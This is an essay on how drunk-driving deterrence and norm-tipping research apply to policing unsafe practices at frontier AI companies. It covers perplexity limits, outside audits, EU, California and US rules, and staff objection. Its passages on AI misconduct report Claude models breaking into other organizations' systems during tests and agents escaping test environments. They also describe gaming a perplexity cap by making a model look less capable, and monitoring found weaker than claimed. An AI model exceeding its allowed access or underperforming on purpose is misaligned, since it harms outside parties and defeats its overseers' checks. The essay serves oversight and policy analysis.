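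Hansen used 95,111 tests from 1999 to 2007 with readings between 0.03 and 0.13. He fitted one line to the drivers below the 0.08 limit and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the limit. He found no bunching of readings just under the limit, which would have appeared if drivers or police had been able to manipulate them. Drivers on the two sides also matched in age, sex, race and how often they had just been in a crash.

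Over the next four years, about 12% of the drivers just below the limit were suspected of drunk driving again, compared with about 10% of those just above it, a 17% lower rate. At 0.15, where Washington's penalties rise again, reoffending dropped by roughly another percentage point.

Because so little else differs at the limit, the heavier penalty almost certainly caused the drop. But many drivers just under the limit were punished too. About 69% of those at 0.079 were fined and 31% were jailed. Crossing the limit raised the average fine by about a third and jail time by 44%. Hansen also counted drivers as reoffenders only if police tested them again or they refused a test, so a driver who kept drinking but drove more carefully would look reformed.

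Hansen's comparison leaves out most of what a drunk-driving law is supposed to do, so the estimate probably understates the full effect of enforcement. Drivers on both sides of the threshold had already been frightened by a police stop, and people who take a taxi because of the law never appear in the records.

The punished drivers may have reoffended less because they were more afraid or because they were more ashamed. At a blood alcohol level of 0.08, fear is a natural explanation, since a conviction means a much heavier sentence next time. But crossing 0.15 does not change the sentence for a further offense, so a driver who thought only about future penalties would have little new reason to stop. Perhaps living through a harsher punishment makes it more vivid, or persuades the driver that the offense was serious. Courts also sent many offenders to victims' panels. Attendance jumped by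 17 percentage points at the 0.08 limit, so some of the drop in reoffending there could come from conscience. But reoffending also fell at 0.15, where attendance did not change.

Even this effect weakened with time. Crossing the 0.08 limit cut reoffending by 30% over the first two years. Over six years, the reduction was 10% among drivers with no earlier test and 20% among drivers who had been tested before.

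Hansen's result is compatible with Ross's finding that harsher penalties achieved nothing, because they studied different people. Ross looked at the driving public, most of whom had never taken a breathalyzer test and could regard any penalty as unlikely. Everyone in Hansen's data had just learned that the police do sometimes catch drunk drivers.

### How rarity raises the cost of offending

Drunk driving declined in the 1980s and did not return to its old share of road deaths, which is hard to explain if crackdowns always wear off. Nick Cowen, who wrote the Works in Progress essay on drunk driving, thinks enforcement set off a change in norms that outlasted the initial fear. More breath tests and penalties deter some drivers. As drunk driving becomes rarer, it looks less normal, so anyone who still does it can expect more guilt and more disapproval from others. Cowen calls this the moral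 cost and counts it alongside the legal penalty. As the moral cost rises, it deters more drivers, which makes drunk driving rarer still.

The people who stop offending along the way are what he calls conditional offenders, who break a rule when doing so seems normal and obey it when it does not. His grandfather, a conscientious Essex doctor who visited patients late at night, was one of them. He also drove home after drinking at the opera, where he saw doctors and judges stagger to their cars. He cut down after a police officer stopped him for driving too slowly, even though he passed the breath test. A smaller group of persistent offenders cares little about what others think, and the police can concentrate on them once the rest have stopped.

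A simple rule makes the argument exact. Suppose that a person offends if

benefit > pF + M(1 − x)

Here p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, so pF is the average penalty an offender should expect. M is the strength of the norm, or how bad a person would feel about offending if nobody else did, and x is the share of people who offend. This bad feeling disappears when everyone offends (x = 1) and rises toward M as offenders become rarer.

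Suppose also that benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population. Some people gain almost nothing from driving home drunk, and others would pay a great deal to avoid leaving the car behind. With a total cost of 25, the quarter of people whose benefit is below 25 obey and the other three-quarters offend. But the share who obey, 1 − x, also feeds back into the cost. The two are consistent when 100(1 − x) = pF + M(1 − x), which gives

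1 − x = pF / (100 − M)

| Expected penalty (pF) | Share who offend with no norm (M = 0) | Share who offend with a strong norm (M = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |

Doubling the expected penalty cuts offending by 10 percentage points without a norm and by 25 with a strong one. The reduction is larger with a norm because the moral cost of offending rises as offending falls. The higher penalty first lowers offending from 75% to 65%, which raises the moral cost from 15 to 21. Adding the penalty of 20 brings the total cost to 41, so offending falls to 59%. That raises the moral cost again, and the steps get smaller until offending settles at 50%.

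The model shows how much a modest penalty could achieve if disapproval grows as offenders become rarer. That growth is an assumption of the model, so the result is not evidence that it happens.

It also shows that feedback alone may not make the change last. If the expected penalty falls back to 10, or drivers come to believe that it has, offending climbs back to 75%, much as it did in Ross's studies. A temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect only under other conditions, such as when everyone gains the same benefit of 50 from offending, M is 60 and pF is 10. If everyone offends, each person expects to lose only 10 by offending, so nobody has a reason to stop. Once nobody offends, anyone who started again would expect to lose 70. A crackdown that briefly raised the expected penalty above 50 would therefore stop everyone from offending, and they would not start again when it ended.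 Real populations lie somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows in advance how close a given practice is to a tipping point.

Under this rule, if all the frontier AI companies follow some unsafe practice, x is 1 and none of them faces a moral cost for it, however bad it would look in a lone offender. A legal penalty or a fall in the benefit would have to make one of them stop before the others faced any moral cost. The rule leaves out disapproval from outsiders, such as customers or possible recruits, who may object to a practice even if every company follows it.

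### Evidence that each feeds the other

Drunk-driving deaths in Britain fell far more than studies of policing and penalties would predict, and Cowen credits norms with much of the difference. But safer roads and cars probably account for most of the fall, which leaves much less for norms to explain than he supposes.

British police carried out 100,000 breath tests in 1971 and a peak of 800,000 in 1998, according to Works in Progress. Ross had studied short bursts of publicity, but this eightfold increase lasted for decades, so drivers were less likely to conclude that the threat was empty. The timing fits Cowen's account only loosely, because drunk driving's share of road deaths stopped falling years before testing peaked. But the share has not returned to its old level since the peak. One would expect it to have done so if fear of a test were the only thing keeping drivers sober.

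*MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), drunk driving Laws, and deterrence* (Durna, 2009) tested more directly whether drunk-driving laws change people's attitudes as well as deterring them with the threat of punishment. Using data on individuals and on whole states over time, it reports strong evidence that the laws changed both attitudes and behavior. It also found that MADD helped to get the laws passed, so MADD's campaigning may have changed people's attitudes too, and some of the apparent effect of the laws may be due to the campaign.

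Disapproval can help enforcement in turn, because the police depend on other people to notice and report offenders. Without it, offences can go unreported. In *Perception of Law Enforcement Officers on Preventing Road Traffic Injury in Vanuatu*, one officer said drunk driving was so common that "no one cares to report" it, and another thought that drivers knew this and carried on. *Injury patients’ perceptions of drink-driving* reports on focus groups with 104 people in Moshi, Tanzania. Participants regarded drinking as normal among motorcycle-taxi riders, and one said that people very rarely reported it.

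In the model, the chance of being caught (p) also depends on the share of people who offend (x). When most people offend, few inform on each other, so offenders are unlikely to be caught. When drunk driving is rare, a friend may take away a drinker's keys or a bouncer may call a taxi before the police get involved. This second loop would make both permissive and strict communities more stable than the simple rule implies. The evidence from Vanuatu and Tanzania is only what some residents and officers said about their own communities, but the mechanism is plausible.

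### Why harsh penalties can fail

By the formula, a 1% chance of a penalty of 2,000 deters as well as a 20% chance of a penalty of 100, but the two do not seem to work equally well in practice. Legislators have an obvious reason to prefer the rarer, larger penalty, since raising a maximum sentence costs little at the time and hiring police costs a lot.

Ross and LaFree found no case in which harsher penalties alone had reduced drunk driving. Finland doubled its maximum sentence from two years to four in 1950. Road deaths then fell, but minor crashes fell more than fatal ones, and multi-vehicle crashes more than single-vehicle ones. Fewer drunk drivers would have produced the opposite pattern. In Chicago, the supervising judge of the traffic court announced that everyone convicted of drunk driving over Christmas 1970 would spend seven days in jail. Officials claimed success when crashes declined,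 but the decline could have been due to chance, and crashes fell proportionally more in Milwaukee, the comparison city.

One likely reason is that people treat a very small risk of punishment as zero, however severe the punishment. Another is that a severe penalty can lower the chance that anyone receives it. Cowen cites a study of juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in the 18th and 19th centuries. English law once prescribed death for some 220 offenses, and Parliament removed the penalty from most of them between 1813 and 1856. After it did so for an offense, the likelihood of conviction rose by an average of 16 percentage points. Jurors were unwilling to hang someone for stealing a handkerchief, so they often acquitted when death was the only sentence. Part of the rise may have come from victims becoming more willing to prosecute and testify once the defendant's life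 was no longer at stake.

Something similar happened in American courts when jail became mandatory for a first drunk-driving offense. Ross and LaFree report that more defendants pleaded not guilty, demanded a jury or failed to appear, and that dismissals and acquittals increased. If doubling the penalty F halves the chance of conviction, the expected penalty pF stays the same.

These reactions are strongest when the act still seems normal. A juror who drives home from parties after a few drinks can imagine being on trial and may see the defendant as unlucky more than wicked. Cowen therefore thinks the order of reforms matters. A society in which judges and doctors drive drunk will resist long prison terms, but it may accept breath tests, fines and short driving bans. These measures deter the conditional offenders, and the public is then more willing to punish the few who remain. British penalties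 rose in this order. The maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving rose from five years to ten in 1993 and to life in 2022, long after most of the fall in drunk driving's share of road deaths. A government that threatened to close an AI company for something all its rivals do might meet the same reluctance that the Old Bailey's judges met from juries.

Harsher punishment can deter crime when the chance of being punished is substantial. After the English riots of August 2011, courts were three times as likely to imprison rioters as people convicted of similar offenses outside the riots, and gave the rioters sentences about two and a half times as long. According to research that Cowen describes, the kinds of crime typical of the riots then fell by 3% across London, while other crimes rose. Around 3,000 of the roughly 13,000 to 15,000 participants received a sanction, or about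 one in five, which is a far higher risk than any drunk driver faced on a given night.

### Messages that nobody enforced

In 1971 Britain raised the maximum fine for dumping litter from £10 to £100, and mass campaigns told the public that society condemned littering. Litter is still a serious problem in much of the country. Cowen observes that many people accepted the rule but defined littering to suit themselves, so later campaigns had to explain that leaving rubbish tidily is also an offense.

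Singapore had a worse litter problem in the 1960s and now has much less litter than any large British city. Its fine for a first offense is about £176, compared with £80 in Britain, but Cowen thinks the difference in enforcement matters more. Singapore's authorities issued three to four tickets for every 1,000 residents in a recent year, while English and Welsh authorities issued 1.5. Since Singaporeans also drop less litter, the chance of a ticket for any one piece must differ by more than those figures suggest.

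The comparison can't prove that enforcement made the difference, because the two places differ in many other ways. People may also litter less where the streets are already clean, as the parking-garage experiment suggests. But that would still be an example of Cowen's argument, since tickets can help make the streets clean.

In the 2000s, film and music fans constantly saw warnings that compared illegal downloading to theft, but everyone knew that the authorities seldom punished ordinary downloaders. Cowen concluded from this that society didn't really mean the warnings. He downloaded an enormous amount of music and film, as did many people he knew, and they felt little guilt. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how people would have behaved without the warnings. But it fits the model, in which a norm has little force while most people break it.

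Warnings can backfire by making an offense look common, which is why a campaign in Montana told young adults how few of their peers drove drunk. Cowen gave up piracy when Spotify and Netflix made it cheap and easy to listen and watch legally. He no longer had much to gain from breaking the rule, though neither his conscience nor the risk of a penalty had changed.

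## Which AI practices could be singled out, detected and penalized

British police could carry out 800,000 breath tests in a year because the law had already defined drunk driving by a blood alcohol limit. The limit gave them a named offence, a line between acceptable and unacceptable levels of alcohol, and a cheap way to find out who had crossed it.

The legal alcohol limit for drivers was somewhat arbitrary. American states lowered it more than once, and drivers just below it were about as drunk as those just above. It worked because a higher reading went with a higher risk of a fatal crash, the same scale applied to every driver, and drivers could lower their reading only by drinking less or waiting.

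Norms need a line that others can detect being crossed, even when no police enforce it, because people follow norms only if they believe enough others do. A company that can't tell whether its rivals keep their safety promises may assume they don't, which gives it a reason to break its own.

"Reckless AI development" is too vague to define an offense, so the table lists five narrower candidates. The last column is a judgment based on what companies, evaluators and lawmakers have written, not on a survey.

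| Practice | Who could see it, and how soon | Do experts agree that it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without a published safety evaluation | Anyone, on the day of release | Largely, but not on what a good evaluation contains |
| Quietly weakening a published commitment | Anyone who compares the old and new texts; a change in practice can stay hidden | On the secrecy, yes; on the change itself, often not |
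| Training past the company's own danger threshold without the promised safeguards | Staff, fairly soon; outside evaluators with deep access, months later | In principle, yes; often not on whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| Using a model internally before assessing it | Staff, at once; outsiders, perhaps never | Partly |
| Running recursive self-improvement with little human oversight | Staff, and evaluators who see internal data | Yes, but not on how much oversight is enough |

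### What outsiders could see

A missing safety evaluation is the easiest lapse in AI to detect, because the document is either there on release day or it isn't. But checking only for publication would let a poor document pass as easily as a good one. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, yet Anthropic would still have passed such a check. Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages, and few outsiders have the time or knowledge to judge a document of that length.

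Changes to a published policy are also easy to spot, but many of them are defensible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy, including a revised threshold for the automation of AI research. The people who wrote the first thresholds had little experience to go on, and a campaign against every revision would punish companies for correcting mistakes. Critics would do better to condemn changes that a company makes without announcing or explaining them, though they would still miss a company that stopped following its policy without changing it.

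Crossing a danger threshold seems the clearest offense of the five, since the company wrote the rule and can hardly call it unreasonable, but someone has to decide when a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

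This shows that informed people with access to the same data can disagree for months about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a safeguard. They disagree partly because tests become less informative as models improve. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models scored so near the top of the company's best task-based tests of automated research that the results could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

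Outsiders are even less likely to see what a company does with a model before release. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal use, so at least one company accepts that a model can be dangerous before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides good evidence for that view. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

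Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30, 2026. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company took seven months to notice what its own model had done, so an outsider without the transcripts would probably never have known. All four cases happened during assessments of the models, so a norm of assessing models before use would not have prevented them, though a norm of isolating models during tests might have.

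The companies most readily condemn recursive self-improvement without oversight. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". It is much less clear what counts as oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

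Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that number, and there is no agreed share of research led by AI at which the practice becomes unacceptable. The share may not even be the right thing to limit, since a company where AI leads most of the research under careful review could be safer than one where it leads a fifth of the research and nobody checks. For now, a company can condemn unsupervised self-improvement with little fear that anyone will show it does the same.

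The practices outsiders can see best are mostly failures to publish information. The more dangerous practices happen inside the company, where critics depend on what staff, invited evaluators or the company itself choose to reveal.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a blood alcohol limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for requiring proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

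Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for doing well at tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Perplexity depends only on pretraining. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text that it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

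log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would give each correct token a probability of 1 and score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, which is, on average, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki chose this measure because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he says he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to work less well at that point. Companies would therefore commit not to pass a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a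 model writes out.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure lawmakers have usually chosen, because it reflects pretraining gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. California's main law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

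Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models have improved in ways that pretraining scores miss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but reached 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

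In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly once a cap leaves companies with no other way to improve. Halving the pace would still be a large change, but the remaining progress would come from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

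A limit on pre-training perplexity would be easier to game than a breath test for drunk driving, because a company could make its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text gives it infinite perplexity. An auditor would catch that at once. Subtler tricks, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time, would be harder to judge, and auditors would need to read the company's training code and data to find them.

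The scores are also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 700 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.56, which makes it seem much closer to any limit. A fairly simple remedy is to use the same text for everyone and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and his co-authors think a competent third party could easily produce a shared test set.

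They worry more that, while companies waited, researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them. Capabilities would then jump when the limit was lifted, a company broke it, or a thief stole the methods. They still think the proposal would be good as it stands, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name one.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed several of the weaknesses himself, including the omission of progress outside pretraining. Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one of several. The more basic problem is the lack of evidence to justify a particular number. Officials in 1970 knew how much more common high alcohol readings were among drivers who had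 caused fatal crashes than among other drivers on the same roads. Nobody has comparable data connecting a perplexity score to a danger, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Crossing a perplexity limit could reasonably trigger an outside inspection, but it would be weak grounds for calling a company reckless.

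### Inspection by invitation

Most outside inspection of frontier companies happens because the companies agree to it. METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows how much such an arrangement can reveal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

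The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

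METR had much better access for a second project that autumn, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. But other experts can't check those conclusions without the redacted evidence. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw it were quite uncertain how to interpret it.

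Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Cotra adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Without an equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply, an AI evaluator mostly has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and another evaluator could reasonably disagree.

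Outside review still helps, partly because it requires the company to look at its own records. Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. Its August report also disclosed that a gap in a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous uses, went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

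Other companies have promised something similar. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has suggested that perplexity could contribute to those standards. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also took self-policing to be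 one of the accord's main terms.

The accord gives critics a standard to cite, since six prominent people have signed a statement that frontier companies should have outside auditors. A signatory whose company refused an auditor would be breaking their word. The accord is less useful for detecting violations, because it doesn't specify what an auditor must be allowed to see or publish.

### What a company can lose

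The European Union has the heaviest fines. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

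By early December, the Commission had not fined Anthropic or OpenAI, the two best-known companies. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. The cases may depend on whether the Act covers such testing, since some lawyers argue that it falls under an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has little power over models that companies are still testing, and several of the worst practices would occur during that stage.

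The investigations would also depend largely on what the companies disclosed. A company that expects to be fined for what it discloses has a reason to search its transcripts less thoroughly. Regulators can reduce this incentive by making failure to disclose a separate and more serious offense.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, goes some way in that direction. It took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, it also covers most of the five practices, at least on paper:

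- They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so training past a threshold without the safeguards that the framework promises could be an offense.
- They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
- They must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

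The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this group. A company that wanted to race ahead could treat that as a minor expense, though a court finding that it had broken its own safety rules might damage it more than the fine. SB 53 also lets each company write its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate. Many of the most capable recent models may also fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if the state counts operations as Kaplan does.

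The US federal government has acted more forcefully than either, under much vaguer rules. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Losing its best products for almost three weeks could cost a frontier company far more than California's maximum fine.

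Such a power can frighten companies without making clear what they should not do. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had not published which models the framework covers or what the thresholds are. The process for designating a "covered frontier model" may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. If the thresholds are secret, companies can't know how to comply with them, and others can't condemn a company for crossing them. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework, according to Fortune's source. Smaller developers suspect that the rules will favor the companies that attended.

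Government testers see some models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. These agreements make it easier to discover a dangerous capability shortly before release, but are less suited to discovering that a company had already used the model internally for months.

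For the practices that matter most, the means of detection are weaker than the penalties. The drunk-driving research found that a penalty deters mainly when people think they are likely to be caught, and few outsiders could catch a company that trained past its threshold or let AI run its research unsupervised. If the Commission had a one-in-twenty chance of discovering such a practice and always imposed the full fine of 3% of turnover, the expected penalty would be 0.15% of turnover. Doubling either the fine or the chance of discovery would raise that to 0.3%, but better detection would also let companies see whether their rivals are complying.

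Failures to publish are the exception, because anyone can see on the day of release that an evaluation is missing. The weak point there is the size of the penalty. Stigma could make up for a small fine, since journalists, customers and possible recruits can check the facts for themselves. The company's own employees are best placed to notice what happens before release.

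## How private worry among AI staff becomes open objection

Employees' disapproval of an unsafe practice helps create a norm against it only if their colleagues know they disapprove. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant concern about safety among workers at some leading AI companies. Such concern can stay private for years and then become public within weeks without anyone changing their mind.

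### Why people who agree can stay silent

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately reject a practice but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found an example at Princeton University in the early 1990s. Students there said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. Students in general can't be less comfortable than the average student, so they were misjudging each other. They saw other students drink without seeing those students' doubts. The Oregon landlords who underestimated how many others would rent to unmarried couples made the same kind of mistake.

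An engineer with doubts about a training run may sit through a meeting in which nobody objects, conclude that the others are content, and say nothing. The others draw the same conclusion from the engineer's silence, so the mistaken impression persists.

People can also know what their colleagues think and still wait for somebody else to go first. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

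Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Somebody still breaks the first window, but everyone else is now waiting for at least two others, so the riot never grows beyond one person. If r people are acting and F(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower, then F(r) people will act next. The crowd stops changing when F(r) = r.

| People already acting (r) | Willing to act in the first crowd | Willing to act in the second crowd |
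|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but a visitor would probably think that the first town was full of radicals and the second had one vandal. Similarly, if many staff at one AI company objected openly and those at another stayed silent, that would not show that the first company's staff cared more.

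The second crowd's calm is also fragile. If one more person broke a window, even by accident, the remaining 98 would follow. Secrecy can stop a riot from spreading. In the first crowd, no one else would join if the person with threshold 1 never heard about the broken window.

A person's threshold for objecting depends on more than how strongly they feel. Two engineers may be equally opposed to a practice, but the one whose visa depends on the job will probably wait for more colleagues to object first. Telling staff what their colleagues really think can correct pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that few others share their view, but it does little for someone who already knows and stays quiet for fear of losing the job.

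### How large a minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many determined people it takes to overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the researchers paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face without conferring. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, according to the supplementary material. Players saw only their own partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name.

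The researchers had also planted participants in each group. Once a name had caught on, the planted participants all switched to a different one and stuck to it. The other players could not tell who they were.

| Planted minority, as a share of the group | Other players who adopted the new name |
|---|---|
| Under 25% (five groups, the largest minority being 21%) | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
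| 31% | All |

In one pair of groups, a single extra planted person separated failure from success.

A quarter can be enough because people judge what is normal from a small sample. The players mostly behaved as if they chose whichever name they had met most often in about their last 12 rounds, a rule that correctly predicted 80% of their choices. If a quarter of a player's partners use the new name, the chance that it came up in at least seven of the last 12 rounds is about 1 in 70, compared with about 1 in 1,500 if only 15% use it. A player who meets the new name that often switches to it, which makes other players more likely to switch too. In the researchers' simulations, people with longer memories were harder to move, and the critical share rose to about 40% when people considered their last 100 encounters.

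Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and there are good reasons not to apply it to an AI company. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer the old name, and a player who tried the new one too early lost 10 cents. In simulations where people valued the old convention twice as much as the new one, a slightly larger minority could still overturn it, but an employee who objects to a training run may be risking a career.

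The experiment also did not account for authority. A name becomes the convention once enough players use it, but a training run continues until the people in charge stop it. A quarter of the staff could object without changing anything, while three people could succeed because nobody else knows how to do their jobs.

Later experiments found more obstacles to changing norms. In 2021 the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler published a laboratory study of groups whose members gradually came to prefer a new option but paid a penalty for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them. They did so even when members chose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Groups did much better when the researchers helped them reach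 a common understanding that change would benefit them.

Sönke Ehret and colleagues ran a coordination experiment around the 2020 American elections. When the options had neutral labels, groups quickly moved to a new norm once the incentives changed. When the same options were labeled with partisan political images, which had no effect on anyone's pay, the groups got stuck in costly disagreement. If AI researchers come to see criticism of a training run as a sign of belonging to a "doomer" or "accelerationist" camp, a persistent minority may harden its opponents' views instead of winning them over.

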